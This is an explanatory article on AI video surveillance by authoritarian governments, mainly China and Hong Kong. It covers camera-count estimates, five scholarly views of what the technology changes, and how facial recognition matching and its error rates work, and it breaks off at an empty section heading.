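# AI video surveillance by authoritarian governments, and whether any other technology watches people on the same scale

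## What AI video surveillance is

AI video surveillance is the use of software to interpret what cameras film. The software finds people and vehicles, identifies some of them, and raises alarms or answers searches without anyone watching the footage. Police forces use it in both democracies and dictatorships. China has built by far the largest system, and most evidence about what the technology does for authoritarian governments comes from there.

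The cheapest way to use a surveillance camera is to record. A shop camera saves its footage to a disk that is overwritten after a few weeks, and nobody looks at it unless something goes missing. Even then, someone has to know roughly where and when to search. A guard watching the monitor can respond while an event is still going on, but can follow only a handful of screens, and not for long. Software removes most of that limit. It turns each face into a list of numbers that it can compare with stored ones, reads number plates, notes clothing and direction of travel, and saves the results as text. Police can then search records from across a city much as a bank clerk searches transactions.

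The camera may be identical in all of these cases. Zhao (2026) reported in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that Hong Kong police launched a street camera network called SmartView in 2024 and switched on facial recognition across it on 16 November 2026. A resident walking past would have noticed nothing, and a count of cameras would not have shown the change either, which is one reason to be wary of such counts.

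Mass surveillance means monitoring a whole population, or a large part of it, not only people already under suspicion. Facial recognition is hard to classify under this definition, because software looking for one wanted man in a railway station has to measure every face that goes by. Whether it counts as mass surveillance depends largely on what happens to the other faces. A system that discards them keeps no record of most passers-by, but one that stores them all with times and places gives the police a log of everyone's movements. Some Chinese officials have plainly wanted such a log. ChinaFile, an online magazine, analysed some 76,000 Chinese procurement notices from 2004 to mid-2020 and found two counties in Gansu province asking, in identical language, for a system that would calculate a daily risk score for every individual it captured.

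### Which governments count as authoritarian

An authoritarian government limits political competition and faces few checks on its power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) uses much the same definition, taken from the political science literature, but distinguishes authoritarian regimes from authoritarian practices, which can occur anywhere. Its six case studies include American number-plate readers and British facial recognition vans as well as systems in China and Russia.

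Democracy indexes rate China, Russia and Iran as authoritarian. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* classes China as a closed autocracy, its lowest category, and Russia and Iran as electoral autocracies, which hold elections that fall short of democratic standards. Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* scores China 9 out of 100, Iran 10 and Russia 12, and rates all three "Not Free". It scores Hong Kong separately, at 41, and rates it "Partly Free".

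The democracy indexes disagree about India. V-Dem calls it an electoral autocracy, while Freedom House gives it 62 points and rates it "Partly Free". EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) gives it 6.96 out of 10 and ranks it 47th of 167 countries and territories, among the flawed democracies. V-Dem does not include India among the 21 countries it considers too close to its line between democracy and autocracy to place with confidence, so the disagreement is more than a borderline call. Evidence from Indian cities is therefore relevant to authoritarian rule only for readers who accept V-Dem's classification.

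### From closed circuits to searchable video

Closed-circuit television, which sends pictures by cable to a fixed set of monitors instead of broadcasting them, dates from the 1940s. For decades it was analogue, and operators either watched live or kept tapes, which they had to wind through to find an incident. Britain adopted it early and widely, and many still considered it the most monitored country in 2017, according to TechNode's *China to have 626 million surveillance cameras within 3 years* (2017).

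Digital cameras on ordinary data networks came next. They mattered because any authorised computer could fetch and process their pictures. China was not especially quick to adopt them. Honovich (2010), in *IMS on China Video Surveillance Statistics*, reported market research that valued the country's video surveillance market at about $1.4 billion in 2009. Networked products were growing faster than analogue ones, but they faced more barriers in China than abroad.

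Facial recognition became much more accurate in the mid-2010s, after developers adopted deep learning. They trained neural networks on very large collections of photographs to learn which features distinguish people, whereas developers had previously chosen by hand which facial measurements to compare. Chinese police quickly bought the new technology. Among the contract awards that ChinaFile examined, the phrase "human face" appeared in one from 2009, about 350 from 2018, and 470 from 2019.

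China could add the new software to Skynet (*Tianwang*), a programme begun in 2005 that put police cameras on city streets. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) cites a 2017 article in the magazine People's Weekly that described Skynet as a countrywide system with 20 million cameras for detecting and recognising vehicles and pedestrians. The article compared 50,000 of the cameras to "50,000 sleepless police officers".

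Sharp Eyes (*Xueliang*) followed in 2015, when nine Party and government bodies issued a joint policy on building and linking public video surveillance. Its name comes from a Maoist saying in praise of people watching one another. Sharp Eyes brought cameras to small towns and the countryside, and it is often described as the rural counterpart to Skynet in the cities. The division is loose, though, and central Shanghai also has a Sharp Eyes platform.

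China aimed to cover 100 percent of "key public spaces" by the end of 2020, but each locality decided what full coverage meant. Officials in the town of Shishan, in Guangdong province, defined it as 100 cameras per square kilometre, or more than 33,000 for the town. In the notice described in ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software*, they sought to buy 30 percent of that number. By comparison, Chicago's government ran about 50 cameras per square kilometre in 2018. Most of the new cameras in China were not built for facial recognition. Chongxin county in Gansu sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019 and listed five as compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple that draws tourists. ChinaFile concluded in 2020 that the national system remained an "unfinished patchwork".

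The latest change is that officers can search stored footage for someone by typing a description. Until recently they needed a picture to start from. Since about 2023 manufacturers have been adding models trained on images together with text. These models can convert a typed phrase and a video frame into the same kind of numerical code, so that software can rank frames by how well they match the phrase. Hikvision, China's biggest maker of surveillance cameras, now sells equipment that retrieves footage in response to a prompt such as "a woman wearing a red hat", according to Olcott's (2026) Financial Times investigation, *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*. Other functions issue alerts when a crowd forms or someone lingers by a bridge.

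The upgrade followed a 2024 directive from the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, and so far it looks cheap. Analysts put spending on the first generation of hardware and installation, in the mid-2010s, at 300 billion renminbi. The 12 recent tenders that Olcott reviewed ran from just under 1 million to about 10 million renminbi per district. One town in Sichuan budgeted 900,000 renminbi for 175 cameras with automatic analysis, or roughly $760 a camera. Some authorities add the new functions by replacing only the servers that collect the video and keeping their old cameras. The tenders are purchasing documents, though, so they are better evidence of what officials ordered than of how well it works.

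### How many cameras China has

Estimates of the number of cameras range from about 350 million to over 700 million, and nearly all of them trace back to one market research firm, IHS Markit. Its *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report 2019* (2019) is based on shipment volumes, which the firm had tracked since 2004. Estimating how many of the shipped cameras are still in use requires an assumption about how long a camera lasts. This assumption matters in China, where, according to one of Olcott's sources, years of heat and humidity have damaged much of the stock from the mid-2010s.

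IHS Markit's estimates have also changed. In 2017 TechNode reported the firm's estimate of 176 million cameras in China for 2016. A later IHS Markit report gave 210 million for 2015 and 349 million for 2018, according to the trade magazine asmag. The 2015 and 2016 figures cannot both be right, so the firm presumably revised its data or method. For 2019 it estimated 770 million cameras worldwide, with about 54 percent, or some 416 million, in China, according to Security Today's *Study* (2019). If China had the same share of the billion cameras the firm forecast for 2021, it would have 540 million.

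All of these totals include private cameras. TelecomTV's *The US has a security camera penetration rate rivalling China’s* shows that the IHS Markit count covers shops and commercial premises as well as city surveillance. With private cameras included, China had one camera for every 4.1 people in 2018 and the United States had one for every 4.6. The two countries differed in who owned the cameras. City surveillance was the largest category in China, and proportionally 4.5 times larger than in the United States, where shops and businesses had the most.

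The higher figures are less reliable. Chinascope's *626 Million Surveillance Cameras Are All over China* presents 626 million as a recent estimate of "public" cameras. IHS Markit forecast the same number in 2017 for 2020, and the estimate is almost certainly that forecast relabelled. The 700 million figure appears in Comparitech's *The world’s most surveilled cities*, which starts from IHS Markit's figure of one billion cameras worldwide, places 700 million of them in China and assigns them all to Skynet. IHS Markit's own figure for China's share would give 540 million, and it is unclear where the other 160 million come from. Assigning all 700 million to Skynet is surely wrong if the total includes shop cameras. By March 2023 the number had become "over 700 million" in news coverage such as Sharma's *Big Brother is watching* (2023).

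The figure of 700 million cameras is also hard to reconcile with others quoted alongside it. Chinascope's *China's Surveillance State* repeats it next to city tallies from an account on X, which give the ten most heavily covered cities nearly 80 million cameras between them. That would leave 620 million for the rest of the country, villages included, or about one for every two people. This is denser than in Guangzhou, which has one for every 2.5 people by the same tallies. At least one of the two sets of numbers is far off, and possibly both are. Song's *IDC predicts China to have 2.76 billion surveillance cameras by 2022* reported an even higher forecast from another research firm, which works out at nearly two cameras per person, but nobody seems to take it seriously now.

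To judge state power, we need to know how many cameras the police can access, and there is little evidence on this. The 20 million in the People's Weekly article is the closest thing to an official count of Skynet, but that figure was already old in 2017, having appeared in accounts from 2013. A figure of 200 million for Skynet has circulated since about 2019. It is suspiciously close to IHS Markit's estimates from a few years earlier for all cameras in China, including private ones.

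Local documents suggest that the police see much less than the national totals imply. Xiqiao, a Guangdong township of roughly 300,000 people that ChinaFile considers advanced in its use of surveillance, planned to buy at least 1,400 cameras in six purchases between 2006 and 2019. That is about one for every 210 residents, compared with the popular national figure of one for every two. Other agencies may have bought more, and the township has had years to add cameras, but the gap is very wide.

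Private cameras do not reach the police automatically. The Changning district branch of Shanghai's police, 上海市公安局长宁分局, stated in a 2026 tender that its video network took in only the cameras the police had built themselves and could not connect others. The branch was seeking to buy that connection, along with a link for sharing video with the district's Sharp Eyes platform. The existing network can register up to a million cameras but relay only 3,000 video streams at once. Software that runs inside the camera avoids this limit because it can send a line of text instead of a video stream, which is part of the appeal of the new models. Some poorer places have probably not finished connecting private cameras, since a district of China's richest city was still buying the link in 2026.

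China very likely has several hundred million cameras, and the government owns a larger share of cameras there than in the United States. There appears to be no public count of how many the police can view, how many feed facial recognition or other analysis, or how many still work. Estimates of the total don't show any of this, though people often quote them as a measure of police power.

AI sharply reduces the cost and the number of people needed to sustain surveillance at scale, though states practised surveillance long before AI, as Sania and colleagues point out. Large numbers of cameras are not new either. Where the system works, police who once had to choose whom to follow can now record everyone and choose afterwards. But phones also reveal where their owners are, internet companies keep records of what people read and write, and some governments have recruited enormous numbers of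 informants. How much does AI video surveillance add to what governments could already do, and can they watch as many people as closely by any other means?

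## Five views of what the technology changes

Most views of what AI cameras add fall into five groups. Some writers see the cameras as a break with everything that came before. A second group thinks phones had already given governments the same power, and a third thinks party committees and informants do most of the surveillance in China. The officials who run the systems describe them as a public service that citizens welcome. A fifth group worries more about governments, elected or not, using the technology without legal limits than about any one device. Several people hold more than one of these views. Most of them have either China or the United States in mind, which makes their arguments harder to compare than they look.

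### A break with the past

Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, make the boldest claim that the technology is new. Bruce Schneier writes about computer security, and Jon Penney is a legal scholar who studies chilling effects, in which people hold back from speaking or acting because they fear being watched. Schneier and Penney compare the coming systems to speed cameras. A speed camera catches one kind of offence, and the fine arrives weeks later. They expect AI systems to notice littering or jaywalking just as easily, identify the offender, add the offence to an official record and impose the fine at once.

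Their Chinese example is Lao Duan, whom the authorities had blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, the city's cameras recognised him at a major intersection. A large electronic billboard nearby then displayed his face, name and identity number, with a message calling him untrustworthy.

Schneier and Penney accept that computers have long recorded where people go, whom they contact and what they buy. In their view, AI adds the ability to interpret all of this together, including the contents of messages, and to answer questions that used to require a human analyst. They see "no real historical precursors". The FBI tracked alleged communists in the 1950s and 1960s with wiretaps, informants and paper index cards. Schneier and Penney consider that programme and East Germany's human network archaic by comparison.

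They worry most about a harm that would develop slowly. Same-sex relationships and marijuana use were once illegal and widely thought immoral. Opinion changed before the law did, but only because some people had broken the rules for long enough to show others that no disaster followed. They argue that this kind of experiment becomes impossible if software catches every breach. The argument is serious but mostly a forecast, since they write about "the near future" and about what will happen if governments deploy such systems at scale.

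Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) rely on Chinese documents in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. They argue that China's present system would have been impossible without the computer vision advances of the 2010s, which they say made facial recognition reliable.

One of their documents is a 2023 purchasing notice from Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district. Officials wanted software to spot illegally parked cars, street vendors and badly placed bicycles, and then "intelligently enforce the law" against them. They expected it to replace the old method of having staff watch monitors or patrol the streets. The platform also had to raise an alarm when a crowd gathered, though the notice did not specify which crowds.

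Ryan and colleagues could not tell how the automatic enforcement works in practice. They suggest drones might issue tickets, or software might look up a car's owner and send a fine. They also warn that vendors and officials both have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do. In the courts, where the Communist Party already controls judges and prosecutors, they describe the new threats from AI as differing in "degree, not type".

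### Phones already reveal as much

An older argument, made mainly by American scholars and former officials, implies that cameras add much less. Swire (2015), in *Testimony by Peter Swire*, gave one of the clearest versions to the US Senate. Swire, a law professor, had served on the panel that President Obama set up to review surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks. The FBI was complaining that encryption left it unable to read suspects' messages. Swire replied that the police were in a "golden age of surveillance" and had gained much more than they had lost.

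Swire listed three gains for police. The first was location data, because a mobile network has to track which cell a phone is in to connect its calls. The second was a record of each person's contacts, which remains available even when encryption hides the content of their messages. The third was the large number of commercial databases that together form a record of someone's life. Swire mentioned video cameras in shops and petrol stations only as a way to locate the few people who carry no phone.

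Outside advisers reached a similar conclusion in a report for ODNI (2022), the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. They wrote that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, log most of their social contacts or keep a record of everything they read, but that smartphones, connected cars and web tracking had produced the same result. Companies now sold information on "nearly everyone" that investigators could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if at all. The advisers added that an agency could use phone location or advertising records to identify every person at a protest, which people also fear facial recognition will make possible.

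Phone data can also be precise. *A bad few weeks for mass surveillance*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a California county that bought location data to track attendance at church services. The county could tell which building on the church's land each person had visited.

People who have used such records rate them very highly. Metadata is the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. Cole's *We Kill People Based on Metadata* quotes Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, as saying, "If you have enough metadata, you don’t really need content." Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, called the remark "absolutely correct" and added that the United States killed people based on such data. The computer scientist Edward Felten was more cautious, telling the Senate that it was no longer safe to assume that metadata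 reveals less than the conversation it describes.

Software has also removed the limit that human attention placed on analyzing phone records. *Reversing Privacy Risks* (2023), a law article, describes how the American prosecutor Patrick Fitzgerald once spent his evenings for months studying records that a simple computer command could now compare in seconds. If AI cameras are new because they automate surveillance, then the analysis of phone records has changed in the same way.

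Schneier himself made a similar argument in 2020, when several American cities were banning facial recognition. *We're Banning Facial Recognition. We're Missing the Point* divides mass surveillance into three steps: identifying a person, combining that sighting with other data, and treating the person differently as a result. Facial recognition is only one way to identify someone, since phones broadcast unique numbers and cars carry plates. A government that lost facial recognition could switch to one of these and continue the other two steps as before.

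These writers were arguing about American law, and none of them were comparing phones with China's cameras. Much of their concern was that agencies could buy data they would otherwise have needed a warrant to get. The argument probably extends easily to an authoritarian state, since a government with few checks on its power has less need to buy the data. Schneier notes in *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* that Chinese companies already share user data with their government. Still, cameras can record the faces of protesters who leave their phones at home.

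### The party does the work

In *The Sentinel State* (2023), Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues that surveillance in China depends above all on human labour. He thinks foreign coverage wrongly puts technology first. He grants that cameras and databases have greatly strengthened the Communist Party's surveillance, but argues that organisation came first and still contributes most.

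In Pei's account, the Chinese Communist Party wants to avoid a repeat of 1989, when it crushed the Tiananmen protests by killing large numbers of people and badly damaged its reputation. Since then it has tried to stop challenges before they start, which Pei calls preventive repression. For this, the police need to know who might cause trouble and what those people are doing now, and a recording that helps to find a culprit afterwards is less useful.

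Pei describes how China organises domestic security in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024). Party bodies called political-legal committees supervise it at every level of the state. The central one sets an agenda each year and passes it down through meetings. The committees then divide the work among the police, universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies. Pei knows of no equivalent bureaucracy in the old Soviet bloc. This bureaucracy lets China manage with a fairly small secret police, because millions of informants, most of them unpaid, do much of the watching.

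Much of that watching is dull and local. Officials and informants check the whereabouts of people the authorities call Key Individuals, including repeat petitioners, members of banned religious groups and former soldiers. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, a local government may assign five people to watch one.

Pei also thinks devices are easier to evade than informants. He told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, that a mask or a hat makes recognition very hard and that aluminium foil stops a phone from revealing its location. People can't take similar precautions against informants because they don't know which colleague or taxi driver is one. Cameras also need constant cleaning in a dusty country, and the local governments that pay for most domestic security are short of money.

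Pei still credits technology with making China's system far more powerful than that of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. He says that when someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai, the Shanghai police know where that person is as soon as their phone comes on. But he also thinks China's organisation alone would put it ahead of the former communist states. He expects foreign governments that buy Chinese cameras to gain much less than China has, because they "cannot import the CCP".

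Pei complains that most coverage of the high-tech side relies on purchasing records, and that almost nobody outside the system knows how it works in practice. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to his own ranking, which puts technology second. His evidence comes largely from yearbooks in which local authorities report their achievements, and it is hard to be sure of the ranking if the way the technical system works is secret.

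### A service that citizens want

The governments that run these systems describe them differently. Beijing Review's *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in a Chinese state magazine, presents AI as a main driver of public safety and of a recent fall in criminal cases. It describes cameras, police robots and fraud detection as part of the Peaceful China Initiative, a national policy that treats economic development and social stability as parts of one task. It also describes benefits for the police. Hua Shuhui, head of the Wuxi police's big data division, said that robotic dogs could enter dangerous places instead of officers.

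Hong Kong's officials have made the most detailed case, perhaps because the public there has some experience of challenging the government. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the “SmartView” programme* (2026), a government paper, describes the scheme as placing cameras where crime is high and many people walk. The city's security chief, Chris Tang, told lawmakers that the police would naturally extend AI from number plates to people, such as to track a suspect. "That is something we must do," he said, according to The Star's *HK to install surveillance cameras with AI facial recognition* (2025). The police already credited the cameras with helping to solve hundreds of cases.

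The public broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported in February that Joe Chow, the police chief, had cited the use of facial recognition in many places around the world. He also said the decision would depend partly on the law and public acceptance.

When facial recognition went live in November, the police gave Zhao a list of limits. Only a small number of trained officers can use it, and a supervisor must approve each search. Officers review whatever the software flags and investigate by other means before they act. The police will delete footage after 31 days and facial recognition data after 180. They also said the software could help find a child lost in a crowd, a use few people would object to. These commitments are more specific than anything in the Beijing Review article, but Zhao mentions no outside body that would check whether the police keep them.

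Chinese officials make the same case even for Xinjiang, the region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. China Daily, a state newspaper, has published the official position that cameras there fight crime, follow common international practice, target no ethnic group and have been "widely supported". Sania and colleagues contradict the claim about ethnicity, describing algorithms that are connected to Xinjiang's cameras and pick out Uyghurs.

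Critics of the Chinese government partly accept the claim of public support, so it deserves more attention than its source might suggest. Pei told Cheung that some people probably think the system is fine if it prevents crime, and gave this as one reason China has seen so little open objection to facial recognition.

### The danger lies in the practice

Foreign precedent can also support the opposite conclusion. In October 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published its *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*. The group coined the phrase "authoritarian use of technology" because it found both democratic and authoritarian governments using the same tools to stifle dissent and control people. The report covers facial recognition, social media monitoring, phone data extraction, mass interception of communications, and spyware. According to the group, all five become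 dangerous in much the same way, when governments use them secretly and their victims have no means of redress.

Sania and colleagues reached a similar position after comparing AI systems in democracies and autocracies. They trace the danger to a long series of choices about what to buy, which databases to connect and who checks the results. Neither the type of government nor the quality of the AI determines those choices, since a fairly crude system can do great harm when nobody has the power to stop it. They argue that the harm is therefore avoidable but already happening, so governments should not wait for more advanced AI before they regulate.

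They pay particular attention to what they call symbolic safeguards, which are checks on paper that make a system look acceptable without restraining it. For example, American police who search one private company's number-plate records must enter a reason, but they often write one too vague to be of any use to an auditor. Hong Kong has promised to log and review every search, but it is impossible to tell from the rule alone whether this safeguard will turn out to be symbolic or genuine.

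In *Authoritarian Surveillance*, an introduction to a 2025 journal debate, Volinz considers one explanation for the overlap between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Democracies may adopt authoritarian tools during emergencies, as exceptions to their normal rules. But the exceptions have become routine, and governments now use them against political opponents and minor offenders as well as terrorists.

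People in this group disagree about the remedy. Privacy International considers some technologies so intrusive by design that nobody should use them. The law professors Friedman and Citron (2024) would allow more, but they want American police to stop unregulated collection of bulk data until democratically accountable bodies have authorised it and basic legal conditions are in place. Their position makes sense only in a country that has such bodies. It is not obvious what would count as a safeguard in China, where the party controls the police, the prosecutors and the courts.

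Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that predictive policing and automated welfare checks have hurt people in democracies, but they blame those harms mostly on neglect, commercial pressure and weak oversight. In China, they argue, the harm is "engineered by design". Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, also saw a difference between regimes in Sania and colleagues' own results. Monitoring and arrests ahead of protests appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while ineffective safeguards were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones. A reader could accept that the practices overlap and still think the type of government matters a great deal.

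### Who can agree with whom

The five views are more compatible than they seem. Schneier holds at least three of them. He thinks that AI surveillance is unprecedented, that the face is only one identifier among many, and that the remedy is law. These positions are consistent if the new development is combining the records, not the camera. He does seem to have changed his position on facial recognition bans. In 2020 he called them the wrong way to fight surveillance, but in 2026 he and Penney listed them among the measures that could slow it down.

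Pei's and Swire's views are also closer than their subjects suggest. Pei's example of what the Stasi lacked is a phone rather than a camera. His argument is compatible with nearly everything Swire said about location records, as long as someone still has to decide whom to look up and then visit them in person.

Even the officials agree with their critics on some points. Beijing Review calls the arrival of AI in policing "a fundamental shift", and Schneier and Penney believe roughly the same. Both sides assume that the systems work. If they work badly, the officials are promising too much and the critics fear the wrong thing. The officials also agree with Privacy International that democracies use the same tools, though they cite this to reassure people, while the campaigners cite it as a reason for alarm.

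Some of the views do conflict, however. Schneier and Penney treat East Germany's reliance on human informants as outdated, while Pei thinks a better-organised version of it is the core of the Chinese state. Privacy International sees video surveillance as a tool of control, while the Hong Kong police see it as a way to solve crimes. Anyone who believes phones already reveal everything must doubt that removing the cameras would make much difference.

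### Where they part

Six questions of fact separate the views, and evidence exists on all of them, though it is much better on some than on others.

Automatic enforcement works only if **cameras identify people reliably**. Ryan and colleagues treat this as largely achieved in the 2010s, while Pei thinks a hat can still defeat the system. The Hong Kong police promise that an officer will check every match, which should catch some errors but also brings back part of the human labour that makes surveillance expensive. Ryan and colleagues report that after the 2022 protests against China's Covid-19 lockdowns, police visited the homes of people who had covered their faces at the protests and had never dealt with an officer there. These visits don't show that the cameras recognised anyone behind a mask, because the police also had phone trackers and biometric databases.

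That episode raises the question of **whether the police have joined their records**. Schneier and Penney's case depends on this, because they think the combination of sources is what is new. Ryan and colleagues consider recognising a face in the street much easier than getting the result to the right department in time to act, and they report that Chinese officials see plenty of work left to do. Pei says that integrated networks are prone to glitches. Until the records are joined, a city's many cameras don't give the police a single view of anyone. Joining them may make it pointless to ask whether the phone or the camera matters more, because each records what the other misses.

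**Whether other tools match the scale** depends partly on what one counts. A phone network holds a location for every customer with a phone switched on. Pei's informants may number in the millions, but by his estimate the main police and party watch programmes list slightly under 1 percent of the population, which is still a huge number of people. The tools also differ in what they record and in how easily people can avoid them. Swire's list of contacts contains information that no street camera can capture, and an informant may hear what somebody says at dinner. Comparing the tools by how many people they cover could therefore give a different answer from comparing them by how much they record about each person.

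Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) make the sharpest challenge to Schneier and Penney on **whether protest falls**. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, they point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as digital control has deepened. Algorithms can hide complaints about unpaid wages or seized land, but people still have the grievance and still talk to their neighbours. Pei adds that the system watches known troublemakers and cannot predict new ones. Carrozza and colleagues admit that surveillance may be preventing some protests, and a count of the protests that did happen can't show whether it is. A government that fails to prevent a demonstration may still identify the people who came, which could discourage the next one.

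**How people respond** to the cameras is just as uncertain. A chilling effect requires people to know, or at least suspect, that someone is watching. Pei believes that most Chinese citizens are unaware of much of the surveillance around them, and if he is right, that surveillance cannot be frightening them into conformity. Chinese officials report wide public support. Carrozza and colleagues suggest that visible surveillance may erode trust in the government and so increase the discontent it is supposed to contain. Schneier and Penney expect the chilling effect to be strongest among groups that the authorities already dislike, which a national survey could easily miss.

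The last dispute is about **what drives adoption**. Officials in China and Hong Kong cite crime and national security. In Xiqiao, the Guangdong township that spent years buying cameras, a purchasing document examined by ChinaFile referred to "the difficult problem of how to control people". Officials had less reason to flatter the public in such a document than in a press statement. Sania and colleagues found that governments of every type tend to cite public safety to justify these systems, often after a security crisis. Stated reasons are weak evidence of motive, because governments can buy the same cameras to reduce crime or dissent.

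Carrozza and colleagues stress that other governments can now buy important parts of China's surveillance system as a finished package. China built the system over decades, on top of an existing network of local officials and neighbourhood committees. The buyers include democracies as well as dictatorships, and Carrozza and colleagues see the package as a dangerous shortcut for states without much surveillance of their own. Pei agrees that the hardware will make such governments more capable but doubts that it will help them very much without a party like China's to use it.

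## How cameras put names to faces, and how often they are wrong

Facial recognition software can name a passer-by only if it has access to a stored photograph of that person with a name attached. It measures how alike two faces are, but two strangers can look more alike than two pictures of one man taken ten years apart. Police can therefore require a closer resemblance to reduce false matches, but the software will then miss more true ones, and no setting eliminates both errors.

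### From a video frame to a match

The software first detects faces by scanning each frame of video for anything with the pattern of a face and drawing a box around it. It may miss a face that is too small, too blurred or turned too far away, and no later step can recover it. The software then aligns each detected face. It finds a few landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and rotates and resizes the image until they sit in standard positions. Without this step, tilting the head would make the same face look like a different one.

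A neural network then converts the aligned image into a face template, usually a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple measurements such as the width of a nose. One company's software generally can't use another company's templates, so a police force that changes supplier has to process its stored photographs again.

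The stored collection does not have to contain names. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), slides from the US standards institute that runs the best-known tests of this software, describes a collection as templates plus whatever information came with each photograph. One of the example labels is for an unknown person seen in London on a given date. Police can link several sightings of the same stranger this way and add the name later.

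The software compares two templates by calculating a similarity score. A common method treats each template as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the faces have nothing in common. The operator chooses a match threshold, and the software reports a match whenever the score is above it.

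Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which the English force published after pausing its own system, explains that raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more wanted people. The scales also differ between products. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, campaigners noticed that Essex had promised to set its threshold at "0.6 or above", a number that came from tests of software made by the Japanese company NEC. Essex was using software from another company, Corsight, which it runs at 55.

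The last step is human review, in which an officer compares the two pictures side by side and decides whether to stop the person. People easily recognise their friends, even in poor photographs, but according to evidence published by the UK Parliament, most are poor at matching unfamiliar faces and overestimate how easy it is.

### One comparison or ten billion

At a passport gate, the software makes one comparison, between the traveller's face and the photograph in the passport. If two strangers have a one in a million chance of matching, someone who borrows a passport at random will almost certainly be rejected. The passport also gives the software a claimed identity to check, which it doesn't have for a pedestrian.

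A watchlist system compares each passer-by with every face on a limited list of wanted people, and raises an alert if any comparison scores above the threshold. A search of a whole population usually starts with one picture, perhaps of an unknown man at a demonstration, and compares it with millions of stored faces. In both cases, the expected number of false matches is roughly the number of comparisons multiplied by the chance that any one comparison gives a false match. The table applies two error rates to each use. Its second row assumes 30 million faces, about the population of Heilongjiang, a province in north-east China.

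| Use | Comparisons | False matches at 1 in a million | False matches at 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One traveller at a passport gate | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| One search of 30 million faces | 30 million | 30 | 0.3 |
| 1 million passers-by in a day, 10,000-name watchlist | 10 billion | 10,000 | 100 |

An error rate that is excellent at the gate makes the watchlist unusable. In the third row, an error rate of one in a million would give officers 10,000 false alerts a day, or about seven a minute. A rate of one in 100 million would give them 100 a day, which a large city's police could handle if they wanted to.

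If searches produce an average of 0.3 false matches each, about 26 percent of them return at least one false match. The figure is below 30 percent because some searches return more than one. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the error rate per comparison and *N* is the number of stored faces. NIST uses a model of this kind to estimate search error rates from one-to-one error rates, but warns that it does not fit every product. Most search software compares the new face with each stored face in turn. A significant minority works differently, and the only way to learn its error rate is to run real searches.

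These numbers are why a search of a whole population usually returns a list of candidates, ranked by how closely their faces match. An investigator then rules people out using age, address or other information. The list can be useful even when the picture is bad. NIST's 2018 evaluation found that for at least 10 percent of images, those of poor quality or showing significant ageing, the software often found the right person but with a score no better than a stranger's, so someone had to decide between them.

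A ranked list without a threshold also has a weakness, because it shows the most similar faces even when the man at the demonstration is not in the collection. A bigger collection makes this worse because it probably contains a closer lookalike. The reviewer then has to tell apart the faces that the software found hardest to separate.

### What the laboratory tests show

On good photographs, the best software now makes very few mistakes. NIST reported in 2018 that the most accurate algorithms missed fewer than 0.2 percent of people in a collection of 12 million, provided the pictures were good portraits. Most of the failures came from injury or many years of ageing. By July 2024, NEC's software missed 0.15 percent, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). At the setting used, one in 1,000 searches for someone outside the collection returned a false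 match. If NIST ran that test on its 12-million-person collection, the false match rate per comparison was about one in 12 billion, far better than either column in the table.

The most recent NIST results date from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells the software, said it came first in most scenarios, including the search of 12 million people's mugshots, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. Vendors choose which NIST results to advertise, but NIST runs the tests itself, so these rankings deserve more trust than a company's own trials.

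A low average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. NIST (2019) searched a collection of 1.6 million American mugshots and found that some algorithms, though not all, produced false matches much more often for some demographic groups. The algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tracks how both false matches and missed matches vary with age, sex and race. Its summary table, last updated in March 2025, covers one-to-one comparisons, so it is only a rough guide to errors in searches.

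Police do not always buy software that is equally accurate across groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that British police were using to search their national database. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, at one of the lower thresholds, searches for white people who were not in the test collection returned a false match 0.04 percent of the time. The rate was 4 percent for Asian people, 0.4 percent for Black men and 9.9 percent for Black women. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

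Those figures became public because the British government commissioned a test and published the results. There appears to be no comparable published test of the software that police use in Xinjiang, so outsiders cannot tell how often it confuses one Uyghur with another.

### Angle, light and masks

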